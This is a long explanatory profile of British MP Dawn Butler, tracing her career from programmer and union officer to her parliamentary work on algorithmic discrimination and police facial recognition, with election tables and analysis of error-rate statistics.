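# Dawn Butler's career, from equalities work to AI policy

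## Butler's working life, elections and offices

Dawn Butler is a British Labour politician and the member of Parliament (MP) for Brent East, in north-west London. She sat in the House of Commons from 2005 to 2010, lost an election, and has been an MP again since 2015. She was a junior minister in Gordon Brown's government, and later Labour's chief spokesperson on women and equalities while Jeremy Corbyn led the party. Since 2020 she has also worked on artificial intelligence (AI). She served on a Commons committee that held an inquiry into it, took part in arguments over police facial recognition, and introduced a bill in 2026 on AI copies of people's faces and voices.

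It would be easy to read this as an equalities politician picking up a fashionable subject late. But the computing came first.

### Programmer, union officer, adviser

Butler was born in east London in November 1969. She went to Tom Hood School in Leytonstone and Waltham Forest College, then started work as a computer programmer and systems analyst (someone who works out what an organisation needs from its computers before the code is written). "I'm a techie person, so I went into computer programming," she said in *Dawn Butler*, a Big Issue interview. Short biographies often omit this job and begin with her later trade union work.

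Butler told the magazine that she left computing after being sexually harassed at work, taking redundancy when the chance came. She then spent a year raising money for charity and thought about becoming a wedding planner, but did "lots of jobs" instead. She later became a union equality officer, a role that involves taking up such harassment cases on members' behalf, though she does not connect the two in the interview.

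It is hard to judge how much technical experience this gave her. *Talking about racism is absolutely exhausting as a black woman*, Sebastian Whale's long interview with Butler from early 2020, covers the job in half a sentence. Neither interview mentions an employer, a date or any system she worked on.

Butler worked for the GMB, a union with members across many trades, and was for a time its national race and equality officer. Colleagues told her to pick her battles. "I was very uncompromising, and I would just fight everything," she told Whale. After the GMB, she advised Ken Livingstone, then mayor of London, on employment and social issues.

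Each British party puts up one candidate per constituency, so in a safe seat the main contest is for the dominant party's nomination. Butler lost two Labour selections, first in Hackney South and Shoreditch and then in West Ham in 2005. She then won the selection in Brent South, where the sitting Labour MP, Paul Boateng, was leaving to become British high commissioner to South Africa. On 5 May 2005 she held the seat for Labour, beating the runner-up by 11,326 votes. She was the third black woman to become an MP, after Diane Abbott and Oona King.

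### Brent South and the Brown government, 2005–2010

Butler made her maiden speech on 24 May 2005. She recalled in PoliticsHome's *Women in Westminster* that about a year later, a Conservative former minister told her over lunch that the Commons terrace was for members only. When she objected, he said she was upset because nobody had recognised her. There were two black women in the Commons at the time, and Butler pointed out that recognising them should not have been hard.

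Her early posts were the usual junior ones. She was parliamentary private secretary to the health minister Jane Kennedy from November 2005 to May 2006, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Dawn Butler*. This is an unpaid job as a minister's aide and link with other MPs. She also joined a select committee on modernising the Commons. Select committees are cross-party groups of MPs that investigate a subject, question witnesses and publish reports but cannot make law.

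Youth policy then became her main subject. In October 2006 she became chair of the all-party group on youth affairs, an informal group of MPs and peers. After Brown became prime minister in June 2007, she was made one of Labour's six vice-chairs, with responsibility for youth, and that November she joined the select committee on children, schools and families. She got her first government post in September 2008, as an assistant whip, one of the MPs who make sure their colleagues turn up and vote with the party.

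On 30 October 2009 Brown made her Minister for Young Citizens and Youth Engagement. She was a parliamentary secretary, the lowest rank in government, and worked from the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments. According to the candidate statement in Who Can I Vote For?'s *Dawn Butler*, the job was to coordinate the government's efforts to interest young people in politics, working with the ministries for schools and justice. The post was new and lasted about six months because the next government did not keep it.

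Ministers and their opposition counterparts address the Commons from the despatch box. No black woman had done so until Butler did in December 2009. She has said that Conservative MPs "tried to belittle me at that moment in history", and that one of them told her with delight that "upskilling" was not an English word.

Sources differ on the other "first" attached to this appointment. Whale calls Butler the first African-Caribbean woman to serve as a government minister, while Big Issue calls her the first *elected* one. The word "elected" is needed because black women had already served as ministers from the unelected House of Lords, including Valerie Amos, born in what is now Guyana, who joined the cabinet in 2003.

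Two news stories in early 2009 were less favourable to Butler. The first concerned an endorsement from Barack Obama, who became US president that January. Butler initially denied that her office had written it, then corrected herself, saying that her staff had written the text with the agreement of Obama's aides and that Obama had signed it when he met her. The second came in March, when newspapers criticised her for claiming the parliamentary allowance for a second home although her main home, in Stratford in east London, was no further from Westminster than her other home in Wembley. Her office said she had moved to Wembley after the 2005 election to serve her constituents. Errors in her claims between 2005 and 2008 had also led to an overcharge of £2,600. She offset most of it against later expenses and repaid the rest.

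### Defeat in 2010, return in 2015

Boundary changes abolished Brent South at the 2010 general election and split most of it between two other seats. Butler stood in one of them, the new Brent Central, and lost to Sarah Teather, a Liberal Democrat whose own seat, Brent East, had been abolished in the same changes. Butler came second with 18,681 votes, a 41.2% share, according to UK Parliament's *Dawn Butler Elections contested*. Ross Watson (2010) reported her defeat the next day in the trade magazine Children & Young People Now, in *Former Labour youth minister Dawn Butler loses seat*.

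The end dates for this period vary by source because MPs lose their seats when Parliament dissolves before an election, while ministers stay on until a new government replaces them. History of Parliament's *Dawn Butler* therefore ends her time in Brent South on 12 April 2010. Listings of her ministerial posts run on to 6 May, the day of the vote, or to 11 May, when Brown left office.

Butler spent the next five years outside Parliament. She designed learning programmes for companies, worked as a public speaker, and sat as a magistrate, one of the lay judges who hear less serious criminal cases in England and Wales. Labour chose her again as its candidate for Brent Central in 2013. Teather did not seek re-election, and Butler won the seat in May 2015 by nearly 20,000 votes.

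Some biographical notes misreport this gap. ICAEW's *Black History Month summit speaker* (2020), a profile from the accountants' professional body, describes Butler as MP for Brent South "since 2005", but the seat had been abolished ten years earlier and she had been out of the Commons for five of those years. Parallel Parliament's *Dawn Butler*, a listing of posts and votes, leaves out her earlier term by giving 7 May 2015 as the date she was first elected. UK Parliament's *Dawn Butler* accurately describes her as an MP "continually" since 7 May 2015.

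Here are the general elections from 2010 on, with the winning margins from UK Parliament's *Dawn Butler Elections won*.

| Election | Constituency | Votes | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2010 | Brent Central | 18,681 | 41.2% | Second |
| 7 May 2015 | Brent Central | 29,216 | 62.1% | Won by 19,649 |
| 8 June 2017 | Brent Central | 38,208 | 73.1% | Won by 27,997 |
| 12 December 2019 | Brent Central | 31,779 | 64.7% | Won by 20,870 |
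| 4 July 2024 | Brent East | 19,370 | 51.2% | Won by 13,047 |

Brent East was again a newly drawn seat in 2024, so its majority can only be roughly compared with the larger one in 2019. Even the smallest of these majorities is comfortable. Judging by these results, boundary changes have been a bigger threat to Butler than voters have, though she told Big Issue that "you always think this election could be your last".

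### On Corbyn's front bench, 2016–2020

Butler returned to Parliament as a backbencher, an MP with no post in the government or on the opposition front bench. One of her early campaigns was against energy companies' charges for households with prepayment meters. She raised the issue in a Westminster Hall debate, which takes place outside the main chamber. A minister replies to these debates, but MPs do not vote on policy.

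In Labour's 2015 leadership election, Butler supported Andy Burnham but "lent" her nomination to Corbyn so that the left would have a candidate on the ballot. By 2016 people were describing her as a Corbyn ally. That September she lost the chair of the parliamentary party's women's section to Jess Phillips, which The Times reported as a victory for MPs rebelling against Corbyn. Butler, the first black woman to hold the post, gave Big Issue a different but compatible account, in which white feminists had carried out a "coup" that a whistleblower had warned her about.

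Corbyn won re-election as leader that autumn and in October gave Butler the new post of Shadow Minister for Black and Minority Ethnic Communities. A shadow minister is an opposition MP who speaks for the party on the work of one government department. The most senior sit in the shadow cabinet.

She held the job for four months. In February 2017 the Commons voted on the bill to trigger Article 50, the clause of the EU treaty under which a member state gives notice to leave. Corbyn put Labour MPs under a three-line whip, the strictest kind of instruction, to vote for the bill, and Butler resigned on 1 February to vote against it. She returned to the same post on 14 June, six days after that year's general election. On 31 August Corbyn promoted her to the shadow cabinet to replace Sarah Champion on women and equalities, and she stayed until 6 April 2020.

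Sources differ on when Butler's women and equalities post gained the rank of secretary of state. Parallel Parliament and TheyWorkForYou both date the full title, Shadow Secretary of State for Women and Equalities, to August 2017. Other accounts date it to September 2018, when Labour announced that in government it would create a separate department for women and equalities. The later date seems more likely because a secretary of state normally has a department to run, and the two listings may apply her final title to the whole period. In either case, her seat in the shadow cabinet dates from 2017.

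### The 2020 deputy leadership contest

After Labour's heavy defeat in December 2019, Corbyn announced that he would resign, and the party held elections for leader and deputy leader at the same time. Butler had been the first to declare for deputy leader.

Candidates first needed support from Labour's MPs and members of the European Parliament. LabourList's *Rolling list* (2020) counted 29 nominations for Butler, third behind Angela Rayner with 88 and Ian Murray with 34. Candidates then needed support from local parties or from unions and other affiliated groups. Local parties gave Butler 82 nominations, more than Richard Burgon (77), Murray (60) or Rosena Allin-Khan (56).

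Butler came last of five candidates in the first round of Labour's 2020 deputy leadership election and was eliminated. She had 50,255 first preferences, or 10.9%, according to LabourList's *Keir Starmer elected to succeed Jeremy Corbyn as Labour leader* (2020). Angela Rayner led that round with 41.7% and won in the third with 52.6%, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank.

LabourList's *6 interesting things about Labour's internal election results* (2020) suggests three reasons why Butler did worse in the ballot than in the local meetings. Her old union, the GMB, nominated someone else, which visibly annoyed her. Burgon had a stronger claim to the left-wing vote. Butler also refused to sign the ten pledges on antisemitism that the Board of Deputies of British Jews had put to candidates, which cost her support in the Jewish Labour Movement. She said the issue was "too important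 to rush" and that Labour should first carry out the recommendations of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the equality regulator, and then agree the next steps with Jewish groups.

Butler herself complained about money. She told Whale that one mailing to the whole membership cost almost £300,000, while her average donation was £12 and she had no union funding. She tried to telephone members one by one, paid for her own travel and hotels, and ran her credit card to its limit. This fits LabourList's explanation, because a union's nomination usually brings help in reaching its members.

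Her 23-page manifesto included proposals on technology. She wanted local parties to have tablets for collecting data, and activists to be trained in digital skills so that they could win arguments online. "Labour party software is very, very bad," she told Whale. Her interest in technology in March 2020 seems to have centred on running the party, and AI does not come up in the interview.

### Backbencher and committee member, 2020–2024

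Keir Starmer, the new leader, left Butler out of the shadow cabinet and gave women and equalities to Marsha de Cordova. Five weeks later, on 11 May 2020, Butler joined the Science and Technology Committee, where PoliticsHome reported that she replaced Chi Onwurah. Onwurah had shadowed the science ministers under Corbyn, and Starmer had given her a science brief again. MPs with front-bench jobs do not normally sit on these committees, so Butler's first sustained work on AI policy in Parliament depended on Starmer dropping her. She took part in the committee's inquiry into AI governance and questioned witnesses on facial recognition.

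Parallel Parliament gives these dates for her committees:

| Committee | Dates |
|---|---|
| Modernisation of the House of Commons | 13 July 2005 – 6 May 2010 |
| Children, Schools and Families | 9 November 2007 – 26 January 2009 |
| Education | 11 May 2020 – 21 September 2020 |
| Science and Technology, later renamed Science, Innovation and Technology | 11 May 2020 – 30 May 2024 |
| Panel of Chairs | since January 2025 |

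Butler's best-known moment of these years came in the Commons on 22 July 2021, when she accused Boris Johnson, then prime minister, of having lied "over and over again" to MPs and the public during the pandemic. MPs may not call one another liars in the chamber, even if the accusation is true. Judith Cummins, in the chair as temporary deputy speaker, asked her to reconsider. Butler asked which was worse, "a weakened leg or a severed leg", and repeated the charge. Cummins ordered her to leave. Almost a year later Butler said that Commons officials had then threatened to call the police if she did not leave the building. Sophia Purdy-Moore (2022), in *Dawn Butler being threatened with police reflects the racism and misogyny*, cited this in the left-wing site The Canary as evidence of how Parliament treats women of colour. The removal is weak evidence for that, since the rule applies to every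 MP and Butler had declined the usual chance to withdraw her words. The police threat would be stronger evidence, but it rests on Butler's own account.

### Since the 2024 election

After Labour won the July 2024 election and Starmer became prime minister, Butler remained a backbencher. That September she ran against one other candidate, Onwurah, for chair of the science committee, on which she had served for four years. The whole House elects most committee chairs by secret ballot, and it had reserved this one for a Labour MP.

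Butler set out her bid in UK Parliament's *Nominations open for Science, Innovation and Technology Committee Chair* (2024), describing herself as a "coder by background". She said her perspective as a black woman whose first job was in programming was important experience for raising bias in algorithms and the data behind them. She listed AI, data harvesting and misinformation as her first subjects, remarking that "the industry cannot regulate itself". She also wanted to know why a laboratory that had cost the government over £1 billion had been listed for sale on a property website. Greg Clark, the Conservative who had chaired the committee until the general election, endorsed her and mentioned her experience as a "former professional coder".

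Onwurah had stronger formal credentials. She was a chartered engineer with 17 years in the telecoms industry, a former head of technology at the communications regulator Ofcom, and had shadowed science ministers for 11 of the previous 14 years. She won by 377 votes to 183, according to Times Higher Education's *Spurned ex-shadow minister takes science select committee role* (2024). Butler has not returned to the committee since, so she has pursued her later work on AI through debates, articles and her own bill.

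In November 2024, just after the Conservatives had chosen Kemi Badenoch as leader, Butler caused another row by reposting a message by the British-Nigerian author Nels Abbey that called Badenoch "the most prominent member of white supremacy's black collaborator class". She quickly deleted the repost. Abbey defended her, saying the line was "clearly satirical". Conservative politicians wanted Starmer to suspend her from the parliamentary party, as he had previously suspended Labour MPs for remarks about senior black Conservatives. Starmer did not suspend her, but said that she "shouldn't have said what she did".

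In January 2025 she joined the Panel of Chairs, whose members preside over Westminster Hall debates and the committees that go through bills line by line. The work is mostly timekeeping. For example, in a debate on Russian-occupied territory, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Ukraine*, Butler spoke from the chair to ask the last speakers to keep to about four minutes.

She has also introduced private member's bills, which come from MPs or peers who are not ministers and seldom become law without government support. Two in 2020 would have let MPs take part in Commons business remotely, one in 2021 dealt with coronavirus, and one in February 2025 would have restricted who may use the title of nurse. According to Parallel Parliament, none of the four got beyond second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles. Butler has rarely rebelled under this government. By the summer of 2025 she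 had voted against the majority of Labour MPs in 12 of 174 votes, and 11 of those were on assisted dying, on which the parties let MPs vote as they liked.

In August 2025, LabourList's *Dawn Butler* reported that Butler planned to stand for mayor of London if Sadiq Khan stepped down. According to Basit Mahmood's *Dawn Butler says she will stand to become the next Labour Mayor*, she was asked whether she would rather be mayor or prime minister on a Mirror web series in which politicians play party games. She said she would "pop my hat in the ring".

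By November 2026 Butler was chairing the London group of Labour MPs. That month, in *Dawn Butler MP* (2026), she asked the government to adopt her fifth bill, the Artificial Intelligence (Consent and Misuse) Bill.

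## Discrimination, from the equalities brief to algorithms

Butler spoke for Labour on discrimination for most of the period from 2016 to 2020, and her later argument about AI also relies on the idea of discrimination. The legal meaning of the term matters because the main objection to her argument is that the law already covers the problem.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

The main statute is the *Equality Act 2010*, which lists nine "protected characteristics": race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy or maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership.

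Under the Equality Act 2010, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. For example, a landlord who turns away black tenants discriminates directly, and cannot justify this by arguing that the policy makes business sense. The Act's definition of direct discrimination allows that kind of justification only for age.

Indirect discrimination happens when a rule or practice applies to everybody but puts people who share a characteristic, including the person complaining, at a particular disadvantage. A minimum height for a job, for example, rules out more women than men. The employer can defend the rule by showing that it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Indirect discrimination doesn't have to be intentional, according to guidance for employers and staff from Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes.

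One part of the Act would matter especially to black women. It covers people who suffer direct discrimination because of two characteristics combined, such as a black woman whose employer treats both black men and white women well. Parliament passed it in 2010, but it was still not in force in April 2026.

### The shadow equalities work

In March 2017, between her two spells as shadow minister for black and minority ethnic communities, Butler used British Sign Language in the Commons to ask about legal recognition for the language. That June she launched the Parliamentary Black Caucus, a cross-party group on issues affecting ethnic minorities. Labour planned to create a separate women and equalities department, but did not get to do so because it lost the 2019 election.

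Her position on gender recognition drew more criticism. The Gender Recognition Act 2004 lets transgender people change their legal sex, and Labour had promised in 2019 to let them do so by self-declaration. In February 2020, during the deputy leadership contest, Butler discussed changes to the Act with Richard Madeley on the television programme Good Morning Britain and said that "a child is born without sex". After criticism, she said she had been referring to gender neutrality and people who identify as non-binary.

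Accounts of these years contain no statement by Butler on algorithms or AI. The closest are her complaints in early 2020 about Labour's party software, which were about campaigning. Parliament had already examined the subject in the 2017–19 session, when the Commons science committee, which Butler had not yet joined, produced *Algorithms in decision-making*. The report has a chapter on applications and bias and looks at data sharing in healthcare, criminal justice and social media.

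### The car stop of August 2020

In an interview published on 4 August 2020, Butler called for the resignation of Cressida Dick, who led London's Metropolitan Police (the Met). She also wanted to end stop and search, the police power to search people in the street, which she called "discriminatory". Five days later the police stopped a car she was in.

Officers in two police cars pulled over Butler and a black male friend, who was driving a BMW, around midday on a Sunday in Hackney, east London. They said the car's registration was from North Yorkshire and took away the keys while they made further checks, according to PoliticsHome's *Boris Johnson says police must act with ‘fairness and equality’*.

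Butler filmed part of the stop. According to The Independent, an officer in the video gives "gang and knife crime" as the reason for police searches. Butler complains that you cannot "enjoy a Sunday afternoon whilst black", and an officer apologises for wasting her time. She later called the stop "obviously racial profiling". She told her fellow Labour MP David Lammy that it "happens every single day to black people", as LBC's *Dawn Butler MP explains her traffic stop to David Lammy* (2020) reported.

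The Met's deputy commissioner, Sir Steve House, gave the police account in PoliticsHome's *Met Police blames ‘human error’ for Dawn Butler stop*. An officer had mistyped the number plate, and the Police National Computer had returned the details of a car from another part of the country. House thought it reasonable to stop a car whose details looked odd. He said the officers did not know the occupants' ethnicity when they ran the check, because the car had tinted windows. After watching the footage, he judged the officers to have been professional and polite. According to House, Butler complained only about the reason for the stop, not how the officers carried it out.

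The typing error explains why the officers thought the car came from Yorkshire, but not their earlier decision to check the BMW, which is what Butler was objecting to. House attributes that decision to the tinted windows. If he is right, the officers did not pick out the driver by race. They could still have been quicker to check an expensive car in Hackney, and Butler complained about people "associating being black and driving a nice car with crime". Such a habit would look more like indirect discrimination if it led the police to stop black drivers more often, but there is no published evidence that these officers had it.

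The Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, rejected the charge. Ken Marsh, who chaired its Met branch, said the stop was "clearly not" institutional racism and that Butler had "carried on as if the world has come to an end", according to LBC's *Dawn Butler "carried on as if the world is going to end"* (2020). *Senior mixed-race officer* (McShane, 2020) reported that the federation's national vice-chair, Che Donald, who identifies as mixed race, said the footage showed "professional and courteous" officers. He did not think policing was institutionally racist, but thought forces should change the policies that made people believe it was. It also quoted the leader of the National Black Police Association, who disagreed and blamed "a biased system that views black people as criminals or drug dealers".

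Marsh also wanted forces to release body-camera footage quickly after such incidents. The footage would help settle arguments about officers' manners, but a recording of the roadside conversation cannot show why they chose to stop the car.

In this incident, the officers acted on a computer record that was accurate but for the wrong car. It would have illustrated Butler's later warnings about trusting a system's output, but she did not mention it in her 2023 speech on AI.

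### The science committee's inquiry

Butler had been on the Science and Technology Committee for three months at the time of the stop. She joined because of Labour's reshuffle that spring, so her appointment is not evidence that she had been trying to move into technology policy.

The committee's inquiry into the governance of AI began in October 2022. Butler attended hearings with AI researchers from Oxford and, in February 2023, with executives from Google, BT and Microsoft. The Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) lists the executives as witnesses. Greg Clark, the Conservative chair, told MPs that Butler had been "clear and persistent" in asking whether the data used to train algorithms contained bias. His remark supports Butler's own written account that she pushed for a strong focus on bias.

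The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (August 2023), set out twelve challenges for governments and put bias first. Clark had used recruitment to explain the problem to the Commons that June. He said that if a company's data reflects the sex or ethnic background of its previous staff, past bias may strongly shape its picture of the ideal candidate. He wanted the rules on AI to deal with this. At the time of the interim report, the committee wanted the government to legislate in the next parliamentary session.

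The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, on 28 May 2024, just before Parliament dissolved for the election. The MPs again asked the government to address the twelve challenges but were more cautious about new laws. According to *Governing the ungovernable*, a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, they advised legislating if the existing approach appeared insufficient. They also wanted ministers to publish an analysis of the gaps in regulators' powers. The committee was worried that British regulators had too little money compared with the big AI developers.

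Butler had already gone further than the committee, which accepted that bias was a serious problem but not that it needed a new law straight away.

### "Automating discrimination"

Butler made her fullest argument on 29 June 2023, in a Commons debate requested by the Conservative backbencher Matt Warman (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). She began by saying that she used to be a computer programmer and liked technology, and compared herself to a designated driver, who enjoys the party but stays sober to get everyone home. She warned that "we will be automating discrimination" unless MPs took the risks seriously.

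The next year she used almost the same phrase in *We must address AI's potential for bias*, an article in The House, a magazine for people in and around Parliament. She did not set out her argument in steps, but it is roughly that Parliament should pass binding rules because data about the past records unequal treatment, systems trained on that data repeat the treatment, and people find automated decisions harder to detect and challenge than human ones.

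Her simplest example was a system for identifying potential chief executives, which picked only men because of the data put into it. She did not name the system, so the story is hard to check, but it is plausible. If nearly all past chief executives were men, a program that looks for similar people will tend to find men.

Some of Butler's other examples have different causes. Body mass index (BMI) is a person's weight divided by the square of their height. Butler pointed out that an astronomer and mathematician devised it in the 1800s to describe the average man, and that doctors now use it to decide who can have certain procedures. She said it discriminates against women, Asian men and black people, and that medical AI built on it will do the same. This bias comes from a poor measure, and could arise even if every doctor had treated every patient fairly. She also mentioned passport software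 that kept reporting people's eyes as closed when they had a disability. Its makers seem not to have tested it on enough disabled people.

These differences affect the remedy. A hospital can stop using BMI or adjust it, and a passport office can test its software on more faces. A record of who got promoted over the past twenty years is harder to repair, because the decisions themselves were unfair.

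Butler gave less evidence of how common the problem is. She said that "many, if not most" AI systems had been shown to contain bias, but gave no count or source. She also read out a letter on the dangers of AI that ChatGPT had written for her colleague Bell Ribeiro-Addy, and took it as a sign that "even AI itself recognises" the problem. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot will write a letter about dangers if asked for one. Two consecutive sentences in the article in The House, on biased training data and on fake text, are nearly word for word from the letter, with no mention of ChatGPT. Butler or her office may simply have been reusing the speech.

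### How a system that never sees race can discriminate

The chief executive example was about sex, but the same thing can happen with race, even if the software has no information about anyone's race. The following example uses invented numbers.

A company wants help in choosing managers, so it trains a program on the records of everyone it has promoted in the past twenty years. It deletes names, photographs and ethnicity first. Most of those people came through one graduate scheme, which took hardly any black recruits, and the program therefore gives high scores to people who were on the scheme. Now 1,000 people apply for promotion:

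| Applicants | Number | On the scheme, so shortlisted | Share shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 800 | 320 | 40% |
| Black | 200 | 20 | 10% |

This looks like indirect discrimination. The company applies one practice to everyone, black applicants do much worse under it as a group, and a black applicant who was not on the scheme loses out personally. It is probably not direct discrimination, because the scores depend on whether an applicant was on the scheme, not on race.

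The company now has to justify the practice. Finding good managers is a legitimate aim, but the program has learned who got promoted, which may not be the same as who was good at the job. The company will struggle to defend the practice as proportionate unless it can show that people from the scheme manage better and that no fairer test would work as well.

Deleting ethnicity also made the problem harder to find, because nobody can calculate the 40% and 10% figures without knowing which applicants are black. A rejected applicant has even less information, since they see only their own refusal and not the other 999 results.

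### Objections in the chamber

Robin Millar, a Conservative, challenged the idea that a system can be biased. He said that a computer "has no understanding of bias or prejudice", that a system contains no bias unless somebody deliberately programs it in, and that people add that interpretation to the results afterwards. Butler told him he was "absolutely right", but then made a different point, which she simplified to "rubbish in, rubbish out", and Millar agreed with it.

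The law on indirect discrimination does not require prejudice, so it can apply even though he is right that software has none. In the promotion example, nobody programmed a preference for white applicants, but the company would still have to justify the result.

Warman objected to the third step, arguing that AI can also help to expose discrimination. The objection has some merit, because a company can run a program on thousands of test applications and compare the results, which it could never do with a human manager. If it does, an automated decision may be easier to check than a human one.

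That only helps if somebody has access to the system and a reason to look. Clark warned that even the people operating an AI system may not know why it has made a recommendation. Jo Gideon, another Conservative, described how the Dutch tax authorities used an AI tool to look for childcare benefit fraud. Its mistakes ruined innocent families financially, and when they tried to challenge the decisions, officials told them that they could not access the algorithm's inputs. The Dutch case supports Butler's third step better than any of her own examples.

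Warman raised the most important objection before Butler made her speech. He said it was "already illegal to discriminate", whether or not a company uses AI in personnel decisions, and that MPs should not waste time "reinventing the wheel". Butler interrupted him with the chief executive example and said they still had to be careful about the data going into new systems. Warman agreed about the danger but still thought Britain largely did not need new legislation. He wanted openness about where organisations use AI.

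Warman had the stronger argument on the law as it stands. A company that shortlisted only men would already face legal trouble under the Equality Act, and Butler's example does not show otherwise. She had once held a similar view. She told the House that extending existing laws had seemed reasonable to her at first, but that the evidence to the committee had changed her mind. She said people needed to know their rights and currently did not.

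That is a stronger reply than her interruption, because a ban on discrimination is of limited use to people who cannot tell that they have been discriminated against. Warman's own example supports this. He described warehouses that record their workers' temperature and movements, from which an employer could infer that someone was pregnant. Acting on that inference would be illegal, but the worker might never find out. New rules could require organisations to test a system for unequal results before using it, and to publish what they find.

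Butler said little about what the binding rules should contain, beyond a "digital Bill of Rights" that would outlaw the most dangerous uses of AI. This left her open to another of Millar's objections. He compared the European Union's bans on certain kinds of AI to banning all factories so that none can make illegal guns. His objection is fair against banning a technology that also has good uses, but it applies much less to a duty to test.

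Paul Scully, the technology minister, replied for the Conservative government. Its policy white paper, published that March, left existing regulators to apply broad principles to AI in their own sectors. Butler had said that this let the technology "off the leash". "I do not think that is right," Scully answered. He said the plan's flexibility would keep it up to date, and that the government had consulted over 130 organisations and had industry's support. He did not respond to the argument about discrimination, although Gideon, from his own party, had just pointed out that the white paper placed no new duties on public bodies to be open about their use of AI or to ensure their tools met non-discrimination standards.

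### AI legislation in late 2026

Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. By June 2025 it had still not introduced a bill. A Conservative MP asked that month when one would come, and the minister Chris Bryant replied that the government would introduce proposals "as soon as we have" them, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

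That November another minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered a written question about standard tests for bias in AI datasets. In his answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that "AI is already regulated in the UK" and listed equality law among the rules that apply. In a second answer that day, also published by Parallel Parliament, he pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a government competition for work on bias. It funded four projects, including one on software that screens job applicants' CVs.

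The UK still appears to have no general AI law in late 2026. That November, Butler repeated her warning about discrimination while promoting her own bill. This time she was addressing a Labour government whose ministers had taken much the same position as Warman.

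## Police facial recognition and the burden of proof

Butler's most specific argument about AI is that when police facial recognition software picks out the wrong person, that person has to prove their innocence against a computer program. Whether she is right depends on how much of the decision is automated and how much is made by the officer.

### From the camera to the officer

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of stored images of people the police are looking for. The Met usually runs it from a van. The software converts the features of each face in the video into a set of numbers, compares these with the numbers for every image on the watchlist, and gives each comparison a similarity score. If a score reaches a threshold the police set beforehand, the system raises an alert and an officer sees both pictures on a phone. The officer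 decides whether they show the same person and whether to stop anyone.

Most people never trigger an alert. The system immediately deletes their measurements and blurs their faces on the officers' screens, according to *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a High Court judgment on the Met's policy.

The system can report a match between two different people, which is a false positive, or miss somebody who is on the watchlist. Raising the threshold for a match reduces false positives but increases missed matches.

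Police also use facial recognition retrospectively, without a camera van. They search a database for faces similar to a picture of an unknown suspect.

### The laboratory tests

The best evidence on accuracy in 2023 came from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) tested the software that the Met and South Wales Police bought from NEC. He sent 405 people, mostly recruited through agencies for acting extras, past the cameras at five real police deployments in the summer of 2022, and compared the video with about 178,000 custody photographs, split evenly by sex and between Asian, black and white people. He used far more photographs than any real watchlist contained so that the software would make enough mistakes to study, then scaled the results down to a list of 10,000, about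 the size the Met used.

At its default threshold of 0.6, the software recognised 89% of the test subjects who were on the list. About 1 in 6,000 people who were not on it would set off a false alert. Earlier versions recognised 72% of listed subjects and had a false alert rate of 1 in 1,000.

On 14 July 2022, one of the test days, about 35,000 people walked towards the cameras on Oxford Street. With slightly stricter settings for detecting faces, the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.6 was 0.014%, so the police could expect 35,000 × 0.00014, or about five false alerts. The table shows the same calculation for other thresholds. Its last two columns use Mansfield's separate estimates from still photographs.

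| Threshold | Listed people recognised | False alerts in a crowd of 35,000 | Per 10,000 black women | Per 10,000 white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 23 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 5 | 2 | under 1 |
| 0.62 | 82% | under 2 | under 1 | under 1 |
| 0.64 | 79% | under 2 (none in the test) | under 1 | under 1 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.56 more than quadruples the false alerts and widens the gap between black women and white men from about two per 10,000 to about nine. A high threshold makes mistakes so rare that few people of any group suffer from them, but the software is still not equally good at telling everyone apart, and the police miss more of the people they are looking for.

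Mansfield concluded that the system was "equitable" for race and sex at 0.6 and above. But under his rules a system passed if any difference between groups was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain it, and passing is easier when the sample is small. Seven people set off false alerts at 0.6 under the settings that gave the 89% result. Four were Asian, three were black and none were white, although white people made 45% of the walks past the cameras. At 0.56, 22 of the 33 people with false alerts were black, and that difference was significant.

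The gap was smaller for the other kind of error, failing to recognise someone on the list. At 0.6 the software recognised 91% of Asian, 89% of white and 86% of black subjects who were on the list. Black women had the lowest rate, 83%, but the difference narrowly missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance. Rates differed more clearly by age, with 84% of people under 21 recognised and 93% of those over 42. Many of the youngest were police cadets who came on the busiest day, when taller people could block the camera's view of them.

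### The hearing of May 2023

Mansfield and Lindsey Chiswick, then the Met's director of intelligence, gave evidence to Butler's committee on 24 May 2023. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee transcript, Butler first asked whether the Met had deleted the data it collected. She then asked whether it was correct that 81% of the people flagged by the technology were innocent. Chiswick did not recognise the figure.

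Butler's figure was a share of alerts, while the laboratory's 1 in 6,000 was a share of everyone who walked past. Suppose four wanted people were in the Oxford Street crowd. The system would probably find three of them and raise five false alerts, so more than 60% of its alerts would be wrong even though it misidentified only one passer-by in 7,000. With the earlier software, a figure like Butler's is quite possible, but that would not make the system "81% incorrect", as she went on to call it.

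Chiswick replied with the Met's own results for that year. Six deployments had produced four correct alerts, no false ones and two arrests. Four alerts were too few to show much about the system's accuracy. If a third of all alerts were normally wrong, four in a row would still be correct about one time in five.

Butler's questioning about the watchlist was more effective. She asked several times for a breakdown by demographic group, and Chiswick said there was none. The Met chose people for each deployment by type of crime and by who was likely to be in the area, and deleted the list afterwards. The Met had "no policing purpose" for keeping the data to analyse it. Butler asked, "But if you do not measure it, how do you know?"

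Mansfield's report gives this question more weight than Chiswick's answer did. Mansfield found that the make-up of the watchlist affects which groups get false alerts, and suggested that forces might be able to check a list for this effect before using it. The Met could have run such a check without keeping the list any longer.

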